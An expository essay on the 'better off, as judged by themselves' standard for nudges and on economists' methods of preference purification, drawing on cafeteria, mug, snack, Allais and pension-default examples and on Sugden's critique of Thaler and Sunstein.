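# The "as judged by themselves" standard and the critique of preference purification

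## What does "better off, as judged by themselves" mean?

Behavioural economics studies how people actually make choices, including the predictable ways in which they choose badly. Its best-known contribution to public policy is the nudge, a change in the layout or wording of a choice that shifts what people pick without taking any option away. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, gives the standard example of a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever food they meet early in the line. Some food has to come first, so any order she picks will affect what people eat, and she can only choose which goal to aim for.

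Sunstein and Thaler gave her four policies to consider. She could arrange the food to make the customers best off, all things considered. She could arrange it at random, or to make everyone as fat as possible, and they assume that nobody would argue for either. Or she could give people what she thinks they would choose on their own, which is what an opponent of paternalism would want. But she may have no way of doing this, because the food always stands in some order, and customers may take fruit when the fruit comes first and cake when the cake comes first. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist" where the order has a significant effect.

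The claim covers only people whose choices move with the display, since a customer with a nut allergy will avoid the walnut cake wherever it stands. But Sunstein and Thaler had evidence that presentation commonly affects choices well outside cafeterias, in decisions where people have a lot at stake. In one study they cite, initial enrolment in a company's retirement plan jumped from 49 to 86 percent when the company began enrolling new employees automatically, leaving them free to drop out. Patients are far more willing to undergo a risky procedure when told that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead. An employer would not become neutral by forcing every worker to make an active choice about retirement saving, because that is also a way of arranging the decision, and some workers would rather not have to choose.

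### Nudges and libertarian paternalism

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) moved the cafeteria example to a city's schools and named the director Carolyn. By rearranging the food, Carolyn raises or lowers the consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. Both she and the figure are fictional, so the story is an illustration, not evidence of how strong such effects are. Thaler and Sunstein call anyone who decides how options are presented to other people a choice architect. Examples include a doctor who describes the available treatments to a patient and the designer of a ballot paper.

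In the book, a nudge is any feature of this choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". People must also be able to avoid it with little effort or expense. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. Thaler and Sunstein call their programme of nudging libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because people are free to opt out, and paternalistic because it deliberately tries to steer them towards choices that will improve their own lives, even when nobody else is affected.

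The freedom left to diners is a matter of degree, as the 2003 article acknowledges. A director who puts the fruit before the desserts barely inconveniences someone who wants dessert. One who moves the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners have to get up again after the meal, makes dessert take more effort to get. She may still be helping some of them, because some people would eat a dessert if it were in front of them but would be glad of help in resisting it. She would need a way to tell which diners these are.

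### Preferences as a measure of welfare

Economists would traditionally have answered this question by looking at what the diners choose. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes this practice. Economists assume that each person has stable preferences, and treat satisfying those preferences as the main test of whether a change does that person good. If Ann takes the soup when she could have had the sandwich, the economist infers that she prefers soup and counts her as better off with it. The great attraction of this method is that the economist doesn't need to decide which food is better. The economist uses each person's own ranking, so it doesn't matter if Bob's is the reverse of Ann's.

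The method works only if Ann's preferences hang together, and economic theory assumes that they do so in three respects.

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, Ann prefers one of them or is indifferent. If she had no view at all on how a concert compares with a good dinner, not even that they were about equal, her preferences could not tell the economist which evening would leave her better off.
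- **Transitivity.** If Ann prefers soup to a sandwich and a sandwich to salad, she prefers soup to salad. If she preferred the salad to the soup, her ranking would run in a circle, and whatever she had for lunch there would be something she liked better.
- **Context-independence.** If Ann prefers soup to a sandwich when the soup is at the front of the counter, she also prefers it when the soup is at the back. Her ranking does not move with features of the situation that have nothing to do with her interests.

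The philosopher Daniel Hausman ties all of these to one idea of what a preference is, in an account that Infante and colleagues discuss at length. For Hausman, to prefer soup is to rank it higher after considering everything you think matters. Transitivity then follows from the logic of "better than". Preferences must be complete to settle every choice a person might face, and context-independence excludes considerations that shouldn't matter.

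The cafeteria customers' choices violate context-independence, which is enough to make the measure fail. If a customer takes cake from one display and fruit from another, the economist's rule implies both that she is better off with cake than with fruit and that she is better off with fruit than with cake. Watching her for longer does not resolve the contradiction. An analyst could rank the foods by how often she chose each, but the result would depend on how often the director had put the cake in front.

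### Mugs and snacks

Experimenters have found the same pattern in real people as in Carolyn's imaginary schoolchildren. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly divided 77 Canadian students into three groups. They gave each "seller" a coffee mug and asked whether the student would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. "Buyers" had no mug and said whether they would pay each price to get one. "Choosers" also had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

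Sellers are best compared with choosers, because both groups faced the same decision. Each student would leave with either a mug or a sum of money, and neither group was richer. But the sellers were thinking about losing a mug, and the choosers about gaining one. Kahneman and colleagues call the result an endowment effect, meaning that people value a thing more once they own it. A second run with 117 students at another university, with the price tags left on the mugs, gave medians of $7.00 for sellers and $3.50 for choosers. Each student was in only one group, so the experiment doesn't show any individual contradicting themselves. The inference relies on random assignment, which makes it unlikely that the sellers happened to like mugs more.

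Suppose the offer is $5. The typical chooser takes the money and the typical seller keeps the mug, so an economist who wants to know whether a student is better off with the mug or with $5 gets two answers. Cost-benefit analysis has the same difficulty, because it compares what the gainers from a change would pay for it with what the losers would accept as compensation. The median owner would need $7.12 to give up a mug and the median non-owner would pay $2.87 for one, so by this test the mug should stay with whoever owned it first.

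In the other experiment, reported in *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered a free snack to employees at banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. The employees chose between fruit (apples or bananas) and unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars, Snickers bars and crisps, for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch, when most people are full, and others late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. The researchers also varied the delivery between these two times, which made four groups of 50. The percentages choosing an unhealthy snack were as follows.

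| | Delivery in the late afternoon (hungry) | Delivery after lunch (full) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose in the late afternoon (hungry) | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch (full) | 56% | 26% |

The 42 percent figure comes from *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003), which presents the results in this form. One of Read and van Leeuwen's own tables implies 44 percent, though their text fits 42. The difference doesn't affect the argument.

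People chose more junk food for times when they expected to be hungry, which is reasonable, but they also chose more of it when they were hungry at the time of choosing. For delivery in the late afternoon, 78 percent of hungry choosers ordered something unhealthy, compared with 56 percent of full ones, and for delivery after lunch the gap was 16 points. Being hungry today is no reason to want a different snack next Tuesday. The researchers inferred hunger from the time of day and did not measure it, so the labels "hungry" and "full" are assumptions about the average employee. The result is still evidence against context-independence, because the time of day at which someone fills in an order is no better a reason than hunger to want a different snack.

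### Which choice was the right one?

Both experiments show that something irrelevant influenced people's choices, but not which choice it distorted. As Infante and colleagues point out, we cannot tell from the difference between $7.12 and $3.12 whether the sellers valued a mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little. We also cannot tell from the snack results whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

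Read and van Leeuwen start from roughly the view that what matters is people's taste at the time they eat the snacks. Loewenstein and colleagues get a neat fit with their theory by supposing that employees who were hungry both times, or full both times, revealed their true preferences. But when the researchers came back a week later, they let everyone choose again. Of the employees who had ordered fruit, between 62 and 82 percent, depending on the group, now took an unhealthy snack. No more than 8 percent of any group switched the other way. Even among those who were full both times, the share taking junk food rose from 26 percent to about 70 percent.

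If the standard is what people prefer when they eat, most of those who ordered fruit had misjudged what would be good for them, and a choice architect who held them to their order would have made them worse off. If the standard is what they planned in advance, they gave in to temptation. Read and van Leeuwen lean towards explaining the switch by temptation, and compare these employees to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They may well be right about the psychology, but that does not settle whether to go by the smoker's promise or the later choice to smoke.

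Other cases are easier. Some energy companies sell exactly the same product under different and confusing tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues are willing to call that a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked by price, which doesn't depend on anybody's judgement, whereas there is no similar way to rank apples and Mars bars.

### The standard and its four conditions

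Thaler and Sunstein's solution is to defer to the judgment people would make under better conditions than those of a lunch queue. In *Nudge* they call a policy paternalistic when it steers people's choices with the aim to "make choosers better off, *as judged by themselves*" (italics in original). They add that people often make bad decisions, meaning decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

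Suppose a customer takes the slice of cake nearest to her. With full attention, she would have noticed the fruit further along. With complete information, she would know what is in the cake and what years of eating it would do to her. Unlimited cognitive ability would let her work out the cumulative effect of a slice a day and weigh it against the pleasure, and complete self-control would let her act on her conclusion. None of these conditions refers to health. She might satisfy all four and still want the cake, and then a director who follows the standard should not hide it. Thaler and Sunstein accept this in principle, saying that sensible people care about taste too and that some overweight people may be choosing rationally.

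Thaler and Sunstein never quite say that the four conditions define "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues read them that way, and so does Sugden (2016) in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, though he thinks the phrase sometimes has a different sense, which concerns people who knowingly act against their better judgement. The first reading is the obvious one, and without something like it the director has very little guidance.

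On this reading the standard refers to a choice that nobody has ever made, since nobody has unlimited cognitive abilities. This does not matter much in easy cases, which common sense can settle without a theory of what a perfectly rational person would choose. *Nudge* has the example of Janet, a university employee who forgets to log on during the annual period for choosing benefits. Her employer can either repeat last year's selections or set them to zero, and Thaler and Sunstein would ask what reflective employees in her position would want. Hardly anyone wants to lose a heavily subsidised health insurance plan, so that should carry over. For a spending account whose money expires at the end of the year, zero is probably the better default, because people's expenses change.

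Some proposals for artificial intelligence rely on the same kind of hypothetical choice. Under coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a machine would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Its builders would face the cafeteria director's problem. They would also have to work out what people would want without their errors, and whether there is a single answer.

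### Why the authors needed it

In their 2003 article, Sunstein and Thaler defined a policy as paternalistic if it aimed to make choosers "better off", without the later clause "as judged by themselves". Their list of conditions was also shorter and omitted full attention. They said that planners should try to measure the costs and benefits of outcomes rather than rely on what people say they are willing to pay. They also said that they did not want to take sides in reasonable disputes about what welfare is.

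Thaler and Sunstein argue that the cafeteria director cannot simply give customers what they would choose on their own, so she is left with the policy of making them best off. If she decides what is best, she is replacing their judgement with her own, however gently she does it. Infante and colleagues compare this to a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be quite right, but the child is not making a mistake by its own standards, because it wants something that really is pleasant. Adults do not like being treated this way. But if the customer who takes the cake is making an error that she herself would want to avoid, steering her away from it looks much more like helping her than overruling her.

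Thaler thinks the clause has this effect. Sugden quotes a reply to critics from Thaler's later book *Misbehaving* (2015), in which Thaler insists that he and Sunstein "have no interest in telling people what to do" and want only to help people reach their own goals.

The customers were supposed to have no true preferences about the food, yet the director is to be guided by their judgement of what makes them better off. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, thinks these ideas are incompatible because the standard relies on a stable underlying ranking, while the behavioural economics behind it has found that people construct their preferences when they face a choice. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes "some ambiguity" in the criterion and treats people who had clear preferences beforehand separately from those whose preferences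 the nudge helps to form.

The most charitable way to reconcile the two claims is probably to say they are about different things. A customer may have no settled ranking of cake and fruit on a given day but still have settled goals, such as staying healthy and enjoying her food. The display changes how she ranks the two foods without changing those goals. I would not be surprised if many people are like this.

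But goals this general don't determine which lunch is best for the customer. She still has to weigh enjoyment against health, and if the way she weighs them also changes with the position of the cake, the director still can't tell which display would make her better off by her own judgment. The standard can guide the director only if the customer, choosing without error, would make the same choice whatever the display. Infante and colleagues observe that Thaler and Sunstein rely on this assumption throughout and never defend it.

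## How do economists work out what someone would choose without error?

Economists cannot observe what the cafeteria customer would choose under Thaler and Sunstein's four ideal conditions, so they have to infer it from her actual choices, some of which may be errors. The field that does this, behavioural welfare economics, tries to measure people's welfare from their preferences while accepting that their choices are often inconsistent.

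Economists usually reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without errors, and use them as the measure of welfare. Infante and colleagues call this strategy preference purification, a phrase they take from Hausman. Many economists also suppose that the person had these consistent preferences all along, in which case they are usually called latent preferences.

Economists have to decide what counts as an error, because a record of someone's inconsistent choices doesn't show which ones were errors. They have done this by several methods, and the preferences they attribute to the person can depend on which method they use.

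### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose the most cautious method. They start from a description of what a person would choose in each of many situations, based on observation or on a model that predicts her behaviour. Each "generalised choice situation", (*X*, *d*), consists of a set of options, *X*, and an "ancillary condition", *d*. An ancillary condition is a feature that may affect her choice but that, in the analyst's view, has no bearing on how good the options are, such as the order of the dishes or the time at which she chooses.

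An option *x* ranks above an option *y* exactly when a person never chooses *y* while *x* is available. Formally, let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options she is willing to choose from the set *X* under conditions *d*. Then *x* ranks above *y* if and only if *y* is outside *C*(*X*, *d*) in every situation where *X* contains both.

Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit comes first, and never takes a stale roll if she can have either. Cake and fruit both rank above the roll, but neither ranks above the other, because she sometimes takes each when she could have had the other. Bernheim and Rangel would have the director accept this ambiguity. The director now knows not to fill the counter with stale rolls, but still doesn't know whether to put the cake or the fruit first.

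The rule is more useful for the coffee mugs. Imagine a student who would want at least $7.12 to give up a mug she owned, but would accept as little as $3.12 instead of a mug if she didn't own one. Whether or not she owns the mug, she prefers it to any sum below $3.12 and prefers any sum above $7.12 to it. Between those figures, her choice depends on whether she owns it. If somebody breaks her mug, the analyst knows that $8 would more than make up for the loss and that $2 would not be enough, but can't say whether $5 would be.

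This ranking cannot be circular, however erratic a person's choices are. Suppose soup ranked above the sandwich, the sandwich above the salad, and the salad above the soup. A customer offered all three would never choose any of them, because each would have another ranked above it. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that she chooses something from any set of options she might face.

Also, if she would choose a dish from a given set under some display, no other dish in that set ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this property makes fewer distinctions. They also prove that when someone's choices are nearly consistent, the results are close to those of ordinary welfare economics, so an analyst can safely ignore small anomalies.

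But a ranking that never contradicts the customer's choices cannot show that a nudge would improve on any of them. To show that, the analyst has to exclude some of the customer's choices.

### Deleting suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst label a choice suspect and discard it when the person misunderstood her options. She may have paid attention to only a few of them, forgotten something relevant or misjudged the consequences of her choice. The analyst then applies their welfare criterion to the choices that remain.

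They give the example of a man who chooses *x* when he hears a description of two alternatives, and *y* when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been dark, his choice of *x* looks like the better guide to what he wants. An eye test or a brain scan showing that he could not have read the text would support the same conclusion. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. People treat this as a mistake, not as evidence that the visitors want to be run over.

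Suppose the cafeteria director finds that customers tend to overlook whatever is at the far end of the counter. The display with the cake first is then suspect, because a customer who took the cake may not have noticed the fruit, and the display with the fruit first is suspect for the same reason. So the director discards the choices made from both displays and looks at what the customer ordered on another day from a printed menu that listed the two dishes together. If she ordered fruit, and no other remaining choice conflicts with that, fruit ranks above cake for her. Taking the cake from the counter then counts as what Bernheim and Rangel call a mistake, a choice in a suspect situation that her choices in other situations contradict.

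This depends on evidence that she overlooked something. If she saw both dishes and took the cake because it was close and looked good, she was not wrong about her options, and the director still can't tell which dish she would choose without error.

Deleting a situation can add rankings but never remove them. An analyst who deletes enough situations will always find that the rest are consistent, since a single choice cannot contradict itself. The reasons for each deletion therefore matter, and Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state them. They observe that claims that an intervention would improve on people's choices, such as Sunstein and Thaler's, depend on assumptions, often implicit, about which choices to trust.

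Temptation is harder to deal with than inattention. The Amsterdam employees who ordered fruit and then took a Mars bar knew what both snacks were. An analyst could discard the later choice as a lapse of self-control, or the earlier one on the grounds that people appreciate chocolate properly only when they are about to eat it. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns alone cannot settle such conflicts.

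If economists asked the employees which of their two choices should count, the employees would have to answer in advance for the answer to settle anything, and that answer would be another choice made at a distance from the chocolate. Using the choice they make more often also has problems, because the count depends on how the analyst divides up the situations, and the circumstances in which people choose best may be rare.

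For some people, such as small children and patients with dementia, nearly every choice may be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. Otherwise they define welfare by the person's own choices, without claiming that those choices reveal a deeper preference. Infante and colleagues still regard the method as similar to preference purification, because the analyst removes choices made with impaired reasoning and treats the rest as authoritative.

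### Modelling how the display works

The director might do better if she knew why the display affects people. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, describe a choice in almost the same way as Bernheim and Rangel. A person chooses from a set of alternatives, *A*, under a frame, *f*, which is any observable feature that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. But they also model the procedure by which the frame affects the choice. In their examples, the choice typically results from both an underlying preference or valuation and a rule of thumb. An analyst who has the right model and knows the frame of each choice can sometimes work backwards to the preference.

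In one model, the frame is the number of alternatives a person can consider. She has an attention ordering, which determines what she notices first, and a preference ordering, which determines what she picks from the things she has noticed. For example, a customer might notice cake before fruit but prefer fruit. If she is in such a hurry that she considers only one, she takes the cake, but if she has time to look at both, she takes the fruit. An economist can therefore infer her attention ordering from her hurried choices and her preferences from her unhurried ones.

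An analyst who ignored the frame would see only that she sometimes chooses each dish. Salant and Rubinstein show that in this model, a ranking that ignores the frame puts one dish above another only when she both prefers it and notices it first. Such a ranking gives equal weight to her taste and the order in which she notices the dishes.

Another of their models concerns advertising. A person gives each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and chooses the product with the highest result. With enough advertisements she will choose anything, so an observer can learn about her weights from her choices only by knowing how many advertisements there were. For example, if she chooses cake when there are three advertisements for cake and two for fruit, but fruit when there are three for each, then the weight she gives fruit is between 1 and 1.5 times the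 weight she gives cake.

Economists can't always infer from people's choices what they would choose without error. Suppose a customer walks along the counter and takes the first dish that is good enough. If cake and fruit are both good enough, she takes whichever comes first, even if she would enjoy the fruit much more. Salant and Rubinstein point out that a planner who controlled the order would want to put the better dish first. But the customer's choices show only which dishes are good enough, so the planner would have to find out in some other way which one is better.

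Economists count as error whatever part of a choice their model attributes to a rule of thumb, but two models can fit the same behaviour and imply different errors. Suppose a customer chooses cake when she is in a hurry and fruit when she has time to think. She may prefer fruit but overlook it when rushed, in which case the hurried choice is the error. Or she may prefer cake but, given time, start to worry about what her colleagues will say, in which case the hurried choice is the reliable one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, warn that conclusions about welfare often depend on a choice between models that are hard to tell apart by observation.

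Salant and Rubinstein are wary of using their framework to measure welfare. They say that equating what people choose with what is good for them requires a strong assumption, and that the two are in principle independent.

### Subtracting known biases

Some economists use a particular model to quantify the errors. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) do this for risky choices in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*. Infante and colleagues explain the method with the example of a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but her answers are inconsistent.

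People's choices are inconsistent by the standard of expected utility theory, which says a person should value a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Bleichrodt and colleagues accept this theory as the right account of how people should choose, but use prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory for that purpose. In it, people distort probabilities and give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size.

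Bleichrodt and colleagues say the best remedy is to ask the patient to reconsider the answers that conflict. When that isn't possible, they propose that the analyst use prospect theory, with estimates of how strongly people distort probabilities and dislike losses, to work out what utilities would have led her to give those answers. The analyst then drops the two distortions, keeps the utilities, and uses expected utility theory to choose on her behalf.

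A version of the economist Maurice Allais's puzzle, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954, shows how the correction works. In the first situation a person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and in the second between Gambles 3 and 4. The table gives the chance of each prize.

| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
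| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. But in both situations, the riskier gamble lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point and offers a 10 percent chance of the larger prize. Under expected utility theory, that trade has the same value both times, so a consistent person picks either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4.

Set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and the utility of $500,000 at 1, and suppose, for illustration, that $2,500,000 has a utility of 1.3. The additional $2,000,000 then adds less than a third as much utility as the first $500,000.

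In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory, a person treats a probability *p* of winning as if it were

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ),

and their estimate of γ for gains is 0.61. This makes *w*(0.10) about 0.186, so a 10 percent chance of the larger prize, with its additional utility of 0.3, is worth an extra 0.3 × 0.186, or about 0.056. That figure is the same in both situations. The cost of the lost percentage point is not. Going from certainty to a 99 percent chance costs 1 − *w*(0.99), about 0.088, whereas going from 11 to 10 percent costs *w*(0.11) − *w*(0.10), about 0.009. The person turns down Gamble 2, because 0.056 is less than 0.088, and accepts Gamble 4, because 0.056 is more than 0.009.

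The correction restores the true probabilities. In both situations, the larger prize now adds 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.03, and the lost percentage point subtracts 0.01. The riskier gamble is better each time, so the purified preferences are for Gambles 2 and 4. The doctor's equivalent here, perhaps a financial adviser, would turn down a certain $500,000 on behalf of a client who said she would take it.

A different utility for the larger prize could reverse this result. With the same weighting function, a person will choose Gambles 1 and 4 whenever that utility is between about 1.05 and 1.47. The correction changes these choices to 2 and 4 if the utility is above 1.1, and to 1 and 3 if it is below 1.1. Savage also settled on 1 and 3 when he reconsidered his own choices. An analyst cannot tell from the two choices in the puzzle which correction is right for a given person, and so needs her answers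 to other questions to estimate her utilities.

Bleichrodt and colleagues remove only the part of her caution that comes from distorted probabilities or an aversion to losses. If she prefers a safe option because extra money would add little to her life, they respect that preference as part of her utilities. In the gambles above, nobody ends up with less than they started with, so all the caution they remove comes from distorted probabilities. But someone who already thought of the certain $500,000 as hers would see the 1 percent chance of nothing as a loss, and the analyst would have to correct for her loss aversion too.

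Removing loss aversion would also give the mug a single value. If sellers ask for more than choosers only because giving up a mug feels like a loss, then without loss aversion the owner's $7.12 would fall to the chooser's $3.12. Bernheim and Rangel would leave the range between the two figures open. Narrowing it to $3.12 depends entirely on the assumption that the sellers made the error.

Suppose the unconscious patient has a chronic illness, and said in the survey that she would accept an operation that might kill her only if it had at least a 90 percent chance of restoring her to full health. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, expected utility theory puts her life with the illness at 0.90. But under Tversky and Kahneman's function, she treats a 90 percent chance as if it were about 71 percent, so the corrected figure is about 0.71. Allowing for loss aversion would lower it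 further. If the doctor can now offer an operation with an 80 percent chance of success, the corrected figure implies that the doctor should operate, even though the patient said she would refuse at those odds. To defend this, one must believe that she would refuse only because she gives too much weight to a small chance of dying, and that doing so is a mistake. Infante and colleagues deny that choices like hers must involve an error of reasoning.

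There is some evidence that the correction makes people's answers more consistent. To measure utilities, analysts can ask what probability of a good outcome would make a gamble as attractive as a certain alternative, as in the patient's survey, or they can ask what certain outcome would be as attractive as a given gamble. Under expected utility theory, the two methods should give the same utilities, but their results systematically differ. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the correction removed the differences.

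The later paper *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) found limits to this. It compared five ways of measuring utility and found that prospect theory fitted the data best overall, but mainly because it did better on comparisons between a certain outcome and a risky one. When both options were risky, it did no better than expected utility theory, possibly because people distort probabilities between 10 and 20 percent less than earlier work had suggested. The Allais example still holds, because it depends mostly on the jump from 99 percent to certainty. In any case, agreement between two measurements shows that the analyst has found a consistent set of utilities, not that the patient would endorse a decision based on them.

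Mistakes are easier to identify in beliefs, because an analyst can check beliefs against the facts. Infante and colleagues describe a method by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who infer what a person believes from the bets she accepts. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads three times, and she would rather have $10 if the next toss is tails than $11 if it is heads. Assuming that she prefers more money to less, she must think that tails is more likely. She is wrong, so the analyst works out what she would have chosen if she had known the true odds. The method works well for coins, but it would not help with a customer who knows everything about cake and fruit and still takes whichever is nearer.

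### Learning from people whom the default does not sway

The methods described so far need either a lot of information about each person or a good model of how that person decides. Often an analyst has neither, and sees each person choose only once. Goldin and Reck show that the analyst can still learn something about what people in a group prefer.

Suppose an employer offers two pension plans, A and B, and randomly assigns each worker one of them as the default. Of the workers, 80 percent end up in A when it is the default, and 40 percent do when B is. If making a plan the default never puts anyone off it, the workers who chose A when B was the default would also have chosen A if it had been the default, so 40 percent of workers choose A either way. By the same reasoning, the 20 percent who chose B when A was the default choose B either way. The other 40 percent take whatever the default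 is. Among the workers who choose consistently, twice as many choose A as B.

The calculation needs four assumptions.

- The default makes no difference to which plan is better for a worker.
- The two groups of workers are alike, which random assignment ensures apart from chance differences.
- A worker who would choose the same plan under either default really prefers it.
- Defaults never repel anyone.

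Without the last of these, some of the workers who went against the default may be contrarians who would have gone against the other default too. Random assignment puts equal shares of contrarians under each default, so counting them makes the split between A and B look more even than it is among consistent workers. The consistent workers would still favor A by at least two to one.

The result does not directly show what the 40 percent who follow the default prefer, and they are the people whom a choice architect can influence. The share of the whole workforce that prefers A could be anywhere from 40 percent, if none of them prefer it, to 80 percent, if all of them do. To narrow that range, the analyst needs to know how the preferences of workers who follow the default compare with those of the consistent workers.

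An analyst can assume that being swayed by defaults is unrelated to which plan a worker prefers, in which case the two-to-one result holds for everyone. A weaker assumption is that the two are unrelated among workers of the same age, pay and so on. The analyst can then compare similar workers and adjust for the differences between the groups.

Goldin and Reck also suggest looking for something that makes people less susceptible to the default without changing what they want. A simpler form for switching plans might do this. Suppose that with this form, 60 percent of workers end up in A when A is the default and 50 percent when B is. Now 50 percent always choose A and 40 percent always choose B. As long as the form has made nobody more susceptible, it has freed 30 percent of the workforce from the default. Of those 30 percentage points, 10 chose A and 20 chose B. These workers prefer B by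 two to one, whereas the workers who were consistent from the start prefer A by two to one. The numbers are invented, but they show why it would be risky to assume that the two groups want the same thing.

Goldin and Reck use data from the company whose retirement plan enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent with automatic enrolment. They calculate that 63 percent of its employees would have made the same choice under either policy, and that 78 percent of these preferred to enrol. Their estimates for the whole workforce depend on what they assume about the other 37 percent.

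| Assumption about employees whom the default sways | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49–86% |
| They are as keen to enrol as the consistent employees | 78% |
| They are no keener to enrol than the consistent employees | 49–78% |
| They are as keen as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| They follow the default because switching would gain them too little to be worth the trouble | 69% |

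The estimate in the second row is probably too high. In groups where more employees chose consistently, a larger share of the consistent employees preferred to enrol, which suggests that the employees whom the default swayed were less keen. But under every assumption in the table, about half the employees or more wanted to be in the plan. That may be all an employer needs to know to choose a default, and Goldin and Reck work it out without knowing how any employee thinks.

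Goldin and Reck count it as an error when someone follows the default but prefers the other option. Their method does not detect a mistake that a person would make under either default. Some employees may stay out of the plan whatever the default is, because they give too much weight to having the money now. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method would record these employees as preferring not to save. Likewise, a customer in the cafeteria who takes the cake wherever it stands would count as preferring cake, even if she wishes every afternoon that she had taken the fruit.

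## Do people want to be nudged, by their own account?

A cafeteria customer who eats cake at lunch and regrets it every afternoon has her own opinion about that choice, which the director could learn by asking her. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein sometimes have people like her in mind when they write "as judged by themselves", but sometimes mean something quite different.

Sugden distinguishes two readings of "as judged by themselves". On the error-free reading, a person's judgement is whatever she would choose under Thaler and Sunstein's four ideal conditions, even if she has never thought so. On the self-control reading, it is a judgement she really holds, perhaps when thinking calmly about her health, and in some sense still accepts while she acts against it. Philosophers call this kind of failure akrasia. He objects that *Nudge* gets its wide scope from the error-free reading and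 its reassuring tone from the self-control reading.

### The cashews and the Planner

The self-control reading fits a story in *Nudge* about a dinner party at Thaler's house. Thaler put out a large bowl of cashews before dinner, saw that his guests were eating enough to spoil their appetites, and took the bowl to the kitchen. The guests thanked him. If they were free to go to the kitchen for more, this was a nudge, much like moving the cake to the back of the counter. Sugden accepts that the guests wanted this nudge. They seem to have felt both an urge to eat the nuts and a wish to resist it, and they endorsed the wish once the nuts were out of sight.

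Thaler and Sunstein explain such cases by describing a person as if she had two selves, a Planner who looks after her long-term welfare and a Doer who feels the temptations of the moment. At the party, a guest's Planner wants to save room for dinner the whole time, but the sight of the nuts tempts her Doer to keep eating. Taking the bowl away removes the temptation, so she stops eating, as her Planner wanted, and nobody has to change her mind.

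A Planner can also underestimate the Doer. Tom, another character in *Nudge*, is on a diet and accepts an invitation to a business dinner, expecting to stop at one glass of wine and skip dessert. Then the host orders a second bottle and the waiter brings the dessert cart. Thaler and Sunstein attribute Tom's misjudgement to a "hot–cold empathy gap", the economist George Loewenstein's term for people's failure, when calm, to foresee how they will feel when tempted. Sugden thinks it is reasonable to say that Tom wants help in keeping to his diet if he had some doubts about his willpower from the start and knows, as he picks up his spoon, that he is acting against his better judgement.

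The Planner resembles the error-free reasoner that Infante and colleagues call the inner rational agent, but Sugden warns against confusing the two. Tom could tell a friend what his Planner wants, but an error-free version of Tom might know things Tom has never heard of and want things that would surprise him.

### Bill's diet and Jane's excuses

*Nudge* also recommends nudges for decisions in which people get little practice or feedback. Most students choose a college only once, and someone can eat a high-fat diet for years with no warning before a heart attack. Sugden calls the person with the high-fat diet Bill. Bill thinks he eats sensibly and, unlike the dinner guests, isn't struggling with temptation, so his diet fails by his own standards only on the error-free reading.

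Sugden allows that an outsider may say Bill made an error of reasoning by ignoring the plentiful evidence he must have come across about fat and heart disease. But Thaler says he wants only to reduce "what people would themselves call errors", and before the heart attack Bill would not have called his diet an error. Thaler could fairly answer that "would" covers what Bill would say if he understood the evidence. But that answer takes us back to the error-free reading, and the case for nudging Bill then depends on what the experts know and he doesn't.

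Sugden objects to the treatment of obesity in *Nudge* on similar grounds. Thaler and Sunstein note that more than 60 percent of Americans are obese or overweight, and conclude that people's current diets cannot be best for their well-being. They infer from these results that people's reasoning must be mistaken, without identifying a particular mistake. They also say that many smokers, drinkers and overeaters pay others to help them make better decisions. This is the right sort of evidence for the self-control reading, but Sugden takes it to concern only a small minority of obese people.

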